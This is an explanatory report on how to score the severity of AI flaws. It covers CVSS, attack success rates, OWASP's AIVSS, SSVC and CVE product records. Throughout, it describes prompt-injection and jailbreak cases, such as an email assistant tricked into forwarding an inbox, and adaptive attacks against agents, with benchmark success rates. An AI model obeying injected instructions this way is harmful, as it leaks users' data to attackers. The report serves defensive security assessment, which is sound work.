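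Wunder and colleagues chose vulnerabilities that seemed likely to cause disagreement, so these results don't show how often scorers disagree in general. But they also concentrated on metrics that depend little on knowing the particular product, so missing information is unlikely to explain the participants' inconsistency on those metrics. They found that the inconsistency had more to do with the metrics themselves than with participants' experience or knowledge of the documentation, which about 30% had never read. Although 85% of participants considered CVSS inconsistent, 80% found it useful.

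Earlier studies also found disagreement in CVSS scoring. Wunder and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Holm and Afridi in which 38% of the ratings differed in severity from NVD's. In a 2020 study by Allodi and others, security experts were more accurate than computer science students but still produced a wide range of scores. That study left out the Scope metric because even the designers of CVSS had trouble identifying its correct value.

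None of these studies covered AI flaws. But Scope and User Interaction are among the hardest metrics to score for prompt injection, so there is little reason to expect scorers to agree more about AI products.

*Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight language models as CVSS scorers on 240 bug bounty reports for which the vendor and the researcher had agreed on a vector. With the best prompts, the models chose the right severity level for 49.58% of the reports, compared with 39.17% for a program that always answered "medium". Most of the models were old by 2026, and newer ones may do better. However, a frontier model in a small follow-up also inferred an account takeover that the report did not claim.

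The models tended to score too high. Feng and colleagues give three reasons: the models treated possible damage as demonstrated damage, treated extensive damage as a change of scope, and scored missing details as the worst case. Reports about AI agents may lead to the same mistakes, since they often describe what an agent could do with its permissions. The official answers were not entirely reliable either, since the two published sets of ratings disagreed on three of the four reports that Feng and colleagues examined for the follow-up.

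This matters for Mansour Bahar and Wazan's main experiment, because their scorers were language models too. They collected 56 attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and model extraction. Three models scored each attack with CVSS and three other systems. The researchers averaged the results and checked the models' reasoning. The scores varied little between attacks, and they concluded that many of the metrics were unsuitable for these attacks.

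The conclusion may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Averaging three scorers' results tends to smooth out differences. To test their method, Mansour Bahar and Wazan compared the models' CVSS vectors with published ones for nine CVEs, and seven matched exactly. But those CVEs had identifiers from 2014 to 2019, so the models could have seen the published scores in training. The 56 attacks also came largely from research papers, but CVSS scores a vulnerability in a particular product. Without a product, an analyst can't tell what an attacker could steal or break, so similar scores are not very surprising.

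*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) also rates threats to language-model systems in general, but it takes into account how each system works. It reviews 198 papers on attacks and defences, gives each threat a severity level and identifies which threats apply to which kinds of system, such as chatbots and agents. Its scenarios also differ in design, for example in where prompts come from and what resources the model can reach. It groups threats by confidentiality, integrity and availability and, like CVSS, leaves out general safety and ethics concerns. Ratings like these can help a company decide what to protect before it builds an assistant. They can't replace a score for a specific flaw, because two assistants with the same design may hold very different data.

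## How should severity reflect an attack that works only sometimes?

The EchoLeak scores assume that the attacker's email works. Many prompt injections work on one run and fail on the next, but CVSS has no metric for the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal. An analyst might reasonably score an attack lower if it works only one time in 20, although the low rate may make little difference to an attacker who can send 20 emails.

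### Why the same input gives different results

Sampling causes most of the variation, but even with sampling turned off, the result depends on what else the model has read. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested an agent built on GPT-4o-mini at a temperature of 0, with the attacker's text placed in one of its tool results. The attack succeeded in 12 of 20 trials when the text was in the first result, in 4 with the second, in 2 with the third and in none with the fourth or fifth. The agent's normal sequence of calls seems to have included only the first three positions, so the agent may often have finished before reaching the later ones.

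Filters add more variation, and the supplier of a hosted model can change how it works without changing its name. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1, in which Anthropic publishes the model's test results, gives an example. When a classifier flags a request as possible hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In one test of prompt injection in coding tasks, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 handled and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is safer, because the classifier determined which requests each model received.

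Professional testers can miss such changes too. Gray Swan, an AI security company, unknowingly tested several Claude models with "thinking", the extra reasoning a model can do before it answers, because a new default setting had switched it on. Anthropic then had to correct results from earlier system cards.

### What repetition does

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

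1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

An attack that works 5% of the time has about a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 attempts, and a 95% chance in 59. The attempts can target different people. If an attacker sends a malicious email to 1,000 users of an assistant, and each email has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak, the attacker will get one leak on average and has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

A single attempt can easily miss a flaw if the attack works only sometimes. In a small test in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), a prompt meant to reveal sensitive information failed in all five trials. When the researchers repeated the same prompt up to 15 times per trial, it succeeded in three of five. Five trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show why a failed attempt to reproduce an attack is a poor reason to close a report.

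### When attempts are not independent

The formula fails completely if sampling is off and nothing else changes, because every repeat then gives the same result. It also fails when the success rate is an average over easy and hard targets. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on 14 tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, with 200 attack attempts per task. With thinking on, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same task, so the success rate was roughly 7.5% in that task and zero in the other 13.

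Published rates over several attempts show the same effect. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from VentureBeat's account of the Opus 4.6 system card, and from the Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 system cards. The last column applies the formula to the rate for one attempt.

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | If independent |
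|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 28 scenarios | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, same 28 scenarios | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5, later edition with 37 scenarios | 0.4% | 4.8% in 15 | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, same 37 scenarios | 0.1% | 1.0% in 15 | 1.5% |

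In every row, repetition helped the attacker, but less than the formula predicts. In some scenarios, most or all of the attacks presumably failed, however many the testers tried.

Attackers who learn from their failures can do much better than the formula predicts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, first with a fixed injection and then with up to 63 revised ones. Against an agent using the model Kimi K2, the fixed injection succeeded on 0.59% of tasks. The formula predicts that independent attempts at that rate would succeed on about 32% of tasks, but the revised attacks succeeded on 95.41%. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the fixed injection succeeded more often (2.05%), but the revised attacks succeeded on only 30.66% of tasks, well below the 73% the formula predicts. The agent that looked safer against the fixed injection was therefore the less safe of the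 two against revised attacks.

The formula is sometimes nearly right. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) sent 174 prompts to a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and sampled two answers to each. The results varied only slightly more than independent attempts would have (a ratio of 1.24). Even so, the estimated chance of success within ten attempts was 99.6% if the attacker varied the prompt and 93.6% if the attacker resent the same one.

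### How far to trust a measured rate

The tests with 28 and 37 scenarios used a benchmark that grew out of a public competition. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models in the competition. For the first edition of the benchmark, the organisers used new scenarios and selected 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. The second edition had 1,804 attacks. The rates therefore describe unusually effective attacks and depend on the edition. The attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts more than doubled from the first edition to the second, although part of the change may come from the second test's use of fallback models.

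The attacker's skill matters even more. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 with thinking on. A stronger Gray Swan attacker, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same scenarios. Anthropic considers this test highly permissive because real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact system they will attack. That is fair, but it doesn't make 2.68% the right rate for scoring severity either.

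Most of these figures come from the company whose models scored best. It tested its own models without safeguards specific to prompt injection, while other companies' models may have had some. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched an independent public tracker that it funds itself, though it also does private evaluations for AI labs. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

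### What a test with no successes can't rule out

Suppose a vendor tries a reported attack 100 times and it never works. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible, the vendor can ask which *p* would give a 5% chance of seeing no successes:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3%

When an attack never succeeds in testing, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate 95% upper limit on its true success rate. With only 20 trials, as in the GPT-4o-mini test, the study's slightly more cautious method gives an upper limit of 16.1%. Even an attack with a true success rate of 3% would have about a 45% chance of working at least once in 20 attempts.

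FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, reported such a result well in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It ran 1,500 jailbreak attacks against each of four models, looking for "universal" jailbreaks that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. A universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find for Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI put the cost for those models at more than $14,200 instead of calling them unbreakable. Even that bound may be too high, because if $14,200 is what the unsuccessful search cost, the shortcut supports only an average cost above roughly $4,700.

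### How CVSS treats race conditions

Ordinary software has unreliable exploits too. In a race condition, the attacker must act in a brief gap between two of the program's steps, and may miss it many times. Under CVSS 3.1, this usually means high Attack Complexity. The Eclipse Foundation describes low complexity as code that works every time, and high complexity as an attack that needs preparation or multiple attempts. NVD's analysts follow a similar rule. They changed one CNA's value from low to high for CVE-2024-36304, citing "Race Condition identified". They changed another from high to low for CVE-2021-26734 after finding, among other things, no race condition.

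If an analyst treated an unreliable version of EchoLeak the same way, Microsoft's score would fall from 9.3 to 7.5. But the metric has only two values, so an attack that works half the time would get the same score as one that works once in a thousand attempts.

CVSS version 4.0 moves race conditions to the Attack Requirements metric. Checkmarx scored a race condition that could give an attacker full control of a server at 8.1 in version 3.1 and 9.2 in version 4.0. If the attacker did not have to win a race, the same flaw would score 9.8 and 9.3, so this requirement lowers the score by 1.7 points in version 3.1 but by only 0.1 in version 4.0.

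### Where the success rate belongs

Attack Requirements is the base metric in CVSS 4.0 that best fits an attack whose success depends on how the model samples its output. FIRST's specification applies the metric to attacks that depend on conditions the attacker doesn't fully control, and notes that such an attack may need several launches against one target. Nearly every installation of a language model uses sampling, but that doesn't rule out the metric, since it also covers race conditions, which are present in every copy of an affected program.

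Attack Complexity fits better if the attempts fail because of a defence, since the attacker then has to get around a security measure, such as a filter that catches 19 of 20 wordings. It fits less well if the model ignores the instruction 19 times out of 20 by chance. An outsider who sees only the failed attempts may be unable to tell these cases apart, so two careful analysts could choose different metrics.

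Exploit maturity is a worse fit. In version 4.0 it records whether exploit code or real attacks exist, so a published prompt qualifies however rarely it works. Version 3.1 rated code that works in most situations below code that always works, but this lowers the score by only 3%.

There is also a good case for leaving the success rate out of the base score, since that score isn't meant to measure risk. Rapid7 (2023) notes that a score comes much closer to risk when it includes the threat and environmental metrics. Multiplying severity by the success rate can make a serious attack look minor. An emailed attack with a score of 9.3 and a success rate of 5% would drop to about 0.5, which is "low", yet it would be expected to work 50 times if sent to 1,000 employees.

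Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* uses success rates as an "empirical stand-in for likelihood", but they only measure how often an attack works once someone attempts it, not how likely an attempt is. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) argues that fixed scores suit AI systems badly because the systems' behaviour varies and drifts. It proposes multiplying likelihood by impact and simulating the uncertainty. A company could use this method to rank its own risks, but the result depends on where and how the company uses the product, so one number couldn't serve everyone who reads a CVE record.

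The most sensible approach is to mark Attack Requirements as present when an attack works only by chance and so needs repeated attempts, and to publish the measured success rate next to the score. A bank whose assistant reads thousands of strangers' emails a day can then treat an attack that works 1% of the time as almost certain to succeed eventually, while a company whose assistant locks an account after one suspicious message can treat the same attack as much less urgent.

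### What a report should state

A useful report on the imaginary email assistant might describe a test in which the reporter sent the same email 200 times on 3 and 4 November, with the assistant's default settings and filters on. The assistant sent the test file to an outside address 10 times, a rate of 5% with a 95% interval of 2.7% to 9.0%. At rates in that range, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is between 43% and 85%. If the 200 trials were spread across ten inboxes, the report should give the result for each inbox, because the interval would be too narrow if most of the successes came from one of them.

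The report should also include the model version, if the reporter can find it, settings such as temperature and reasoning, and whether another model could have answered. In Cisco's tests, turning on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of attacks spread over a conversation from 88.3% to 43.5%, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. Cisco also wants developers to publish a separate success rate for each attack strategy, since models differ widely in which strategies they resist.

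The definition of success can change the rate as much as the settings do. Wang and Zhang put a secret marker in the attacker's text and tracked it through four stages across 950 runs: whether the text reached a model, stayed in its output, passed to another agent and finally led to an action. For the email assistant, counting every summary that repeats the attacker's instruction will give a higher rate than counting only files that leave the inbox.

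If the attacker could revise the prompt, the report needs to include the number of attempts allowed. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports the share of scenarios in which *k* adaptive attempts all fail, and limits each search to 320 calls. It also states that the Gemini models ran without their safety classifiers or outside defences, so the results describe the models, not Google's products. Developers often publish less. In a comparison from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave rates for several numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt-injection results for Gemini 3.

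With these details, a vendor can work out how many trials to run. If an attack has a reported rate of 5%, the vendor needs 59 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If it then changes the model and 100 new trials all fail, the change almost certainly helped, because at the old rate that would happen only 0.6% of the time. But the new rate could still be 3%, more than half the old one.

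## Do scoring methods made for AI improve on CVSS?

CVSS has no metric for how often an attack works or for how much an AI agent can do once someone has tricked it. The most detailed attempt to fill such gaps is the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), from OWASP, a foundation whose volunteers write free guides to software security. OWASP published version 0.5 in 2025 and planned to call the next release 1.0, but after more than 1,000 public comments it released version 0.8 instead. Huang (2026) announced the release on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. Version 0.8 appears to be the latest.

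### How AIVSS works

An analyst starts with the flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score, *C*, and rates the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. The descriptions below are condensed from the rubric in OWASP's version 0.8. The last column gives the ratings for the imaginary email assistant.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone in non-critical settings | Acts alone in production | 1 |
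| Tools | None, or read-only | Reads and writes within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools | 0.5 |
| Natural language | Plays no part in control | Helps find information | Directly drives actions | 1 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals | Uses broad signals to decide | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Some variation, strict limits | High variation, weak limits | 1 |
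| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers within a session | Remembers across sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching | Takes on different roles | 0 |
| Other agents | Works alone | Works with one or two | Complex coordination | 0 |
| Self-modification | None | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or run code it writes | 0 |

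The ratings add up to a total, *F*, which is 5 for the email assistant. The formula is:

- Uplift = (10 − *C*) × *F*/10 × *T*
- AIVSS = (*C* + uplift) × *M*

*T* is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit exists (the default) and 0.5 if no exploit is known. *M* is 1 if mitigations are weak or absent (the default), 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong. The severity labels are the same as in CVSS.

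Suppose the assistant summarises each message as it arrives, and a published prompt makes it forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The attack needs no account and no action by the user, and it causes a high loss of confidentiality but no other harm. An analyst who treats the assistant and the mailbox as one system would score this 8.7 under CVSS 4.0.

1. The room left above the CVSS score is 10 − 8.7 = 1.3.
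2. The uplift is 1.3 × 0.5 × 0.97 ≈ 0.63.
3. With no mitigation, AIVSS is 8.7 + 0.63 ≈ 9.3, so the flaw goes from high to critical.

If the developer makes the assistant ask before it sends anything, the autonomy factor drops from 1 to 0 and the score drops from 9.3 to 9.2. This safeguard would stop most leaks, but it barely changes the score because a high CVSS score leaves little room for the factors to affect the result. For a flaw in the same assistant with a CVSS score of 2.1, the same change would lower AIVSS from 5.9 to 5.2.

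The analyst can also count the confirmation step as a mitigation. If they rate it as strong, the score falls from 9.2 to 6.2, which is medium. This single judgement about *M* changes the score by 3 points, whereas all ten factors together can add at most 1.3. Strong mitigation can also bring the AIVSS score below the CVSS score. In an example from the security vendor Spektion, a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0 has an AIVSS score of 7.2 with partial mitigation, but would have scored 5.8 with strong mitigation.

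### What changed from version 0.5

Version 0.5 used an average instead:

AIVSS = (*C* + *F*)/2 × *T*

OWASP gave the two parts equal weight because it considered the flaw and the agent around it equally important. With the same total of 5, the email assistant would score 6.6 under this formula, which is medium, not critical. (The factors are slightly different, since version 0.5 has goal-driven planning where version 0.8 has natural language.)

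Both versions score the same ten scenarios:

| Scenario | CVSS | *F*, version 0.5 | AIVSS 0.5 | *F*, version 0.8 | AIVSS 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Orchestration of several agents | 8.3, later 9.4 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
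| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Critical systems | 6.9 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

The average was a problem in the supply-chain scenario, where an attacker plants code in an open-source library and takes over any machine that runs an agent built with it. Version 0.5 rated this as medium because the agent's abilities added little to the danger, which is a poor reason to halve the score of a complete takeover. Version 0.8 fixes this.

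But version 0.8 also pushes scores towards the top of the scale. Its CVSS scores for the ten scenarios cover all four severity levels, from low to critical, whereas seven of its AIVSS scores are critical and three are high. OWASP tells users to treat scores with the same label as equivalent, so a security team with ten flaws like these would have seven equally urgent ones, compared with three under CVSS.

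Version 0.5 has arithmetic errors too. In seven of the ten scenarios, the total is higher than the sum of the ratings printed beside it. For example, the ratings for tool misuse add up to 7.0, but the total is given as 8.5. OWASP wrote that it had "adjusted" the totals "to align with the specified risk ranking", which may explain the differences. With the correct sums, cascading failures and orchestration would fall from high to medium. The totals in version 0.8 are correct.

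### A flaw, an agent or an attack?

Under version 0.5, assessors are supposed to calculate one fixed factor total for an agent, whatever the vulnerability, but the version's examples use a different total for each scenario. Under version 0.8, they are supposed to rate the factors for each vulnerability, although most of the rubric describes the agent. Some of the ratings in version 0.8's examples describe neither the agent nor the vulnerability. In the supply-chain scenario, opacity is rated 1 because the doctored library looks just like the real one, but the rubric defines opacity by whether anyone can trace the agent's decisions. Given these inconsistencies, it is not surprising that the total for this scenario went from 1.0 to 6.5 between versions.

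On any of these readings, the score depends on how an organisation has set up its agent, so a CNA couldn't put a single AIVSS score in a CVE record and expect it to be right for every customer. AIVSS is more like the environmental metrics in CVSS, which customers fill in themselves.

Used that way, it can lead to sensible advice. When most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP recommends restricting the agent, such as by removing tools or shortening its memory. This suits prompt injection, since nobody knows how to reliably patch the model against it.

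The formula works badly for flaws with no security impact. If *C* is 0, AIVSS is *F* × *T*. In an agent with the email assistant's ratings, the jailbreaks for picking a lock and for making a biological weapon would both get 4.9 instead of 0, so a developer still couldn't use the scores to rank them.

AIVSS doesn't solve the problem of unreliable attacks either. Version 0.8 says that unpredictable agents call for a shift from "exploitability" to "probability", but its formula doesn't include an attack success rate. Unpredictability can only raise an agent's score. If the email assistant became deterministic and obeyed the malicious email every time, its score would fall from 9.3 to 9.2. OWASP reasons that nobody can fully anticipate what a non-deterministic agent will do, even with tested mitigations. That is a fair reason to worry about the agent, but it doesn't help much in judging how severe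 a particular attack is.

### Counting the same danger twice

OWASP's method can count the same feature of an agent more than once. CVSS 4.0 already covers harm to systems beyond the vulnerable one, and OWASP tells analysts to judge this harm by everything the agent can reach through its tools and connections to other agents. Analysts then rate tools and other agents again as factors. In the tool-misuse scenario, the agent's link to internal development systems produces three high impact values in CVSS and contributes to the maximum rating for both factors. The email assistant's confirmation step can count three times, as user interaction in CVSS, as lower autonomy and as a mitigation.

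OWASP's defence is that an agent's abilities are "force multipliers". It gives the example of an SQL injection with a CVSS score of 8.0, which is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. This argument works if someone scored the flaw without considering the agent, as might happen with a bug in a database library, but not if the analyst has already followed OWASP's instructions and counted the agent's reach in the CVSS score.

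The double counting has a limited effect on the most serious flaws because they already score near 10. Tool misuse, for example, gains only half a point. The double counting matters more for flaws that start in the middle of the scale, where it can change the severity label.

### Where the numbers come from

OWASP chose the values by expert judgement. It picked the three-point scale to make ratings repeatable, and it calls its value of 0.67 for strong mitigation a "provisional anchor" that it will adjust when organisations report how well their mitigations work. All ten factors have equal weight, so an agent that can rewrite its own tools gets the same increase as one that takes instructions in plain English. CVSS also relies on expert judgement, but FIRST's experts compared whole vectors, which gives some protection against weighting a metric far too heavily or too lightly.

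In December 2025, OWASP asked contributors to rank its ten risks. They put goal and instruction manipulation among the top three, but it has the lowest score in both versions of AIVSS. They ranked cascading failures near the bottom, yet version 0.8 scores them at 9.4. OWASP treats the survey as one input for future calibration, and suggests that cascading failures ranked low because they follow from other failures. The goal-manipulation scenario is also mild, with an assistant giving inaccurate results. Still, the survey provides little evidence for the scores, especially since the respondents were contributors to the project.

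OWASP also warns users not to average AIVSS scores, because they are ordinal. They rank flaws, but the gap between 5 and 6 need not equal the gap between 9 and 10. CVSS scores have the same limitation, yet the AIVSS formula subtracts, adds and multiplies them.

A web tool called *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization* avoids this arithmetic by sorting flaws, first by whether a team has confirmed that a risk factor is present in the agent, then by CVSS severity. A medium flaw in an agent with a confirmed risk factor therefore ranks above a critical flaw in an agent the team hasn't evaluated. This order could be dangerous for a company with many unevaluated agents.

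### Do different people get the same score?

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) tested this with version 0.5 on threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, which is for payments made by AI agents. One person scored the threats, and eight others from universities and industry then rated the CVSS metrics and the ten factors without seeing which severity level would result. Their ratings gave the same severity level as the first person's in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%).

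This is encouraging, but severity levels are a coarse measure. If most threats fall in the same level, people will often agree by chance, and the percentage doesn't correct for that. Version 0.8 makes such agreement even more likely. For an unmitigated flaw with a CVSS score of 8.7 and a working exploit, any factor total from 2 to 10 gives a critical score, so two analysts could disagree on nearly every factor and still choose the same label.

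Nobody has tested AIVSS and CVSS on the same flaws, so the study doesn't show that AIVSS is more consistent. AIVSS certainly takes longer, because it adds ten ratings and two multipliers to a CVSS assessment, which Wunder and colleagues found takes about five minutes on average. Some of these additions require knowledge of the agent's design that an outside researcher won't have.

Scorers may disagree most about the mitigation multiplier. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3 for a different scoring method. They chose the same level for 60% of the controls and were within one level for 96.7%. They tended to disagree when documents described a safeguard but there was no evidence that anyone enforced it. Analysts using AIVSS have to make nearly the same distinction to choose between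 partial and strong mitigation. For the original email assistant, that choice determines whether the score is 7.7 (high) or 6.3 (medium).

Agreement would not make the scores right. To find out whether AIVSS predicts harm, someone would need to score many agents and then record which ones attackers damaged, and how badly. OWASP's plan to collect data from organisations could be a start, if those organisations report failures as well as successes.

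### An action instead of a number

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Jonathan Spring and others developed, replaces the score with a decision tree. The user answers a few questions to arrive at an action. Mansour Bahar and Wazan describe one tree for suppliers, who develop patches, and another for deployers, who install them. Suppliers consider whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, its technical impact, its usefulness to attackers and its effect on safety. Deployers also consider exploitation, along with how exposed their system is, whether attackers can automate the attack and how it could affect people.

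CISA has its own decision tree, and the "signs of urgency" on the PyTorch record are CISA's answers to three of the tree's questions. The remaining question is how much the product matters to an organisation's mission and to people's well-being. Only the organisation can answer that, so the record can't contain the final action. The possible actions range from "Track" (fixing the flaw on the normal schedule) to "Act" (fixing it as soon as possible).

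SSVC avoids some of the trouble with AIVSS. Nobody has to decide how much half a point for opacity should count, and two companies with the same email assistant can openly reach different decisions if, for example, one uses it for newsletters and the other for patients' letters. SSVC's question about safety could also help with jailbreaks, because a supplier could treat instructions for a weapon more seriously than instructions for picking a lock.

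SSVC also has gaps for AI flaws. A tree that tells a deployer when to install a patch is of little use if there is no patch, although the tree's owner could add actions such as removing a permission or switching the agent off. None of its questions covers attack success rate. Mansour Bahar and Wazan also worry that people will interpret the questions differently, that companies whose systems rely on numerical scores will find SSVC hard to adopt, and that it suits organisations with overlapping roles less well. A company that builds an assistant on another firm's model has overlapping roles, because it is both a supplier and a deployer.

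Switching to SSVC could greatly change a company's priorities. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared several scoring systems, including SSVC, on published CVEs and found almost no agreement beyond chance. SSVC's results also varied considerably with the value chosen for mission and well-being. The study concludes that the systems assess vulnerabilities from fundamentally different perspectives, so the low agreement doesn't show which of them is wrong.

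OWASP is drafting an SSVC method for agents and wants people to use it with AIVSS. *AAGATE* (2025), a design for a platform that supervises AI agents, already combines the two. It scores incidents with AIVSS and passes the scores to a decision tree based on SSVC, which chooses the response. This gives the score a clear use, but an inflated score may lead the platform to shut down an agent that needed only a small change.

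### Microsoft's severity scale

A developer can also publish its own scale, as Microsoft has done. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a machine learning supplement to Microsoft's "bug bar", the guide its staff used to sort ordinary vulnerabilities. Microsoft (2023) announced a severity classification for AI systems with three new categories, to give its engineers and outside researchers a common way to discuss the impact of a report.

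Microsoft publishes a table of severities for common types of flaw and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. It describes the table as a guideline, so its staff can depart from it. One category, inference manipulation, covers flaws that let an attacker change a model's response to individual requests without changing the model itself. This would include prompt injection but not a poisoned model.

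A researcher can look up a flaw in such a table before reporting it, without rating ten factors or knowing how the product works inside. But the scale belongs to one company. Microsoft and another developer may mean different things when they call a flaw "important", and each company judges its own products. The scale is therefore a good way to manage one company's reports but a poor replacement for CVSS in public records.

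### Simulated losses and attack trees

CORTEX, the 2025 research method that multiplies likelihood by impact, deals with uncertainty more directly than AIVSS. If tests put the success rate of the malicious email between 2.7% and 9.0%, and a company expects 200 such emails a year, it should expect roughly 5 to 18 successful attacks. A simulation can draw many values from that range, combine them with a range of costs and show how likely a very bad year is. The company still has to estimate the number of emails and the costs, which are probably harder to measure than the success rate.

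*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) uses attack trees, an older technique from security engineering. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the branches show the ways to reach it. Some branches are alternatives, while others contain steps that must all succeed.

An attacker might want to steal the email assistant's inbox. The model must first obey the attacker's text. Suppose it does so 5% of the time. The data can then leave either by email or through a web address that the model opens. If the developer adds a confirmation step for email, and careless users approve one malicious request in ten, the email route succeeds only 0.5% of the time. But the web route still succeeds 5% of the time, so the confirmation step does not lower the attacker's overall chance of success until the developer closes that route too. AIVSS would lower the assistant's autonomy rating and might give it credit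 for a mitigation, but the score would not show that the web route was still open.

An attack tree omits any route the analyst didn't list, and multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the steps are independent. Because the tree describes a whole system, it takes much longer to build than a CVSS vector. That effort makes more sense for a bank deciding where to put safeguards than for a CNA that has to score dozens of reports a week.

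## How can a record say which AI models are affected?

A severity score is only useful to people who can tell whether they use the affected product. PyTorch users can tell by checking a package name and version number. A model may have no version number, or its name may stay the same while the model behind it changes.

### How a scanner finds affected software

CVE records list products in an array called `affected`. According to the CVE Program's guide to the record format, each entry needs either a vendor name and a product name, or the URL of a package collection and the name of a package in it. The entry also needs version information.

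A program finds the status of an installed version by looking for a matching version or range in the entry. If nothing matches, the program uses the entry's default status, which is "unknown" unless the CNA chose something else. Every range needs a version type, because the order of versions depends on the numbering system. For example, `1.0.0-cr1` comes before `1.0.0-m1` in semantic versioning but after it in Maven, a tool for building Java software.

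CNAs can write vendor and product names however they like, so programs have trouble matching them. CPE names and purls are more regular. A CPE name for PyTorch 2.5.1 looks like this:

`cpe:2.3:a:linuxfoundation:pytorch:2.5.1:*:*:*:*:*:*:*`

The "a" stands for application, and the vendor, product and version follow. The asterisks leave seven other attributes open, such as edition and language. The purl is shorter:

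`pkg:pypi/torch@2.5.1`

A purl can also have a namespace, qualifiers and a subpath. Ecma International's *Package-URL specification* sets the separators, which give the full pattern `pkg:type/namespace/name@version?qualifiers#subpath`.

Suppose a scanner checks a company's server that runs PyTorch 2.5.1. The Python package manager reports "torch" and "2.5.1", which is enough to build the purl. The scanner searches for CVE records that list `pkg:pypi/torch` and finds one that covers versions before 2.6.0, so it raises an alert. To use the CPE name instead, the scanner needs a mapping from "torch" to the Linux Foundation's "pytorch". If the record has only a CPE name and the company's inventory has only purls, the scanner may find nothing, and the company may wrongly conclude that it is safe.

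### Purls in CVE records

CVE records have had an optional field for purls since 29 October 2025, when the CVE Program released *CVE Record Format version 5.2.0*. This was still the latest release in May 2026. A CNA that uses the field must also give one of the older pairs of names, and must leave the version out of the purl so that all version information stays in one place.

In *Supporting Package URLs in CVE*, Brinker argued for the purl field because CPE covers open-source software poorly. NIST has to add each new CPE name to its central dictionary, and it can be slow to do so. (NVD's narrower enrichment makes this more of a problem.) Brinker wanted to keep CPE too, because purls suit software distributed through package managers, and many major products, such as Microsoft's and Oracle's, are not. Most hosted models aren't distributed through package managers either.

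The initial target was that, after six months, about 5% of new CVE records would have a purl within three months of their creation. Brinker suggested replacing existing purls with CPE names and prohibiting purls in future records if too few CNAs used them.

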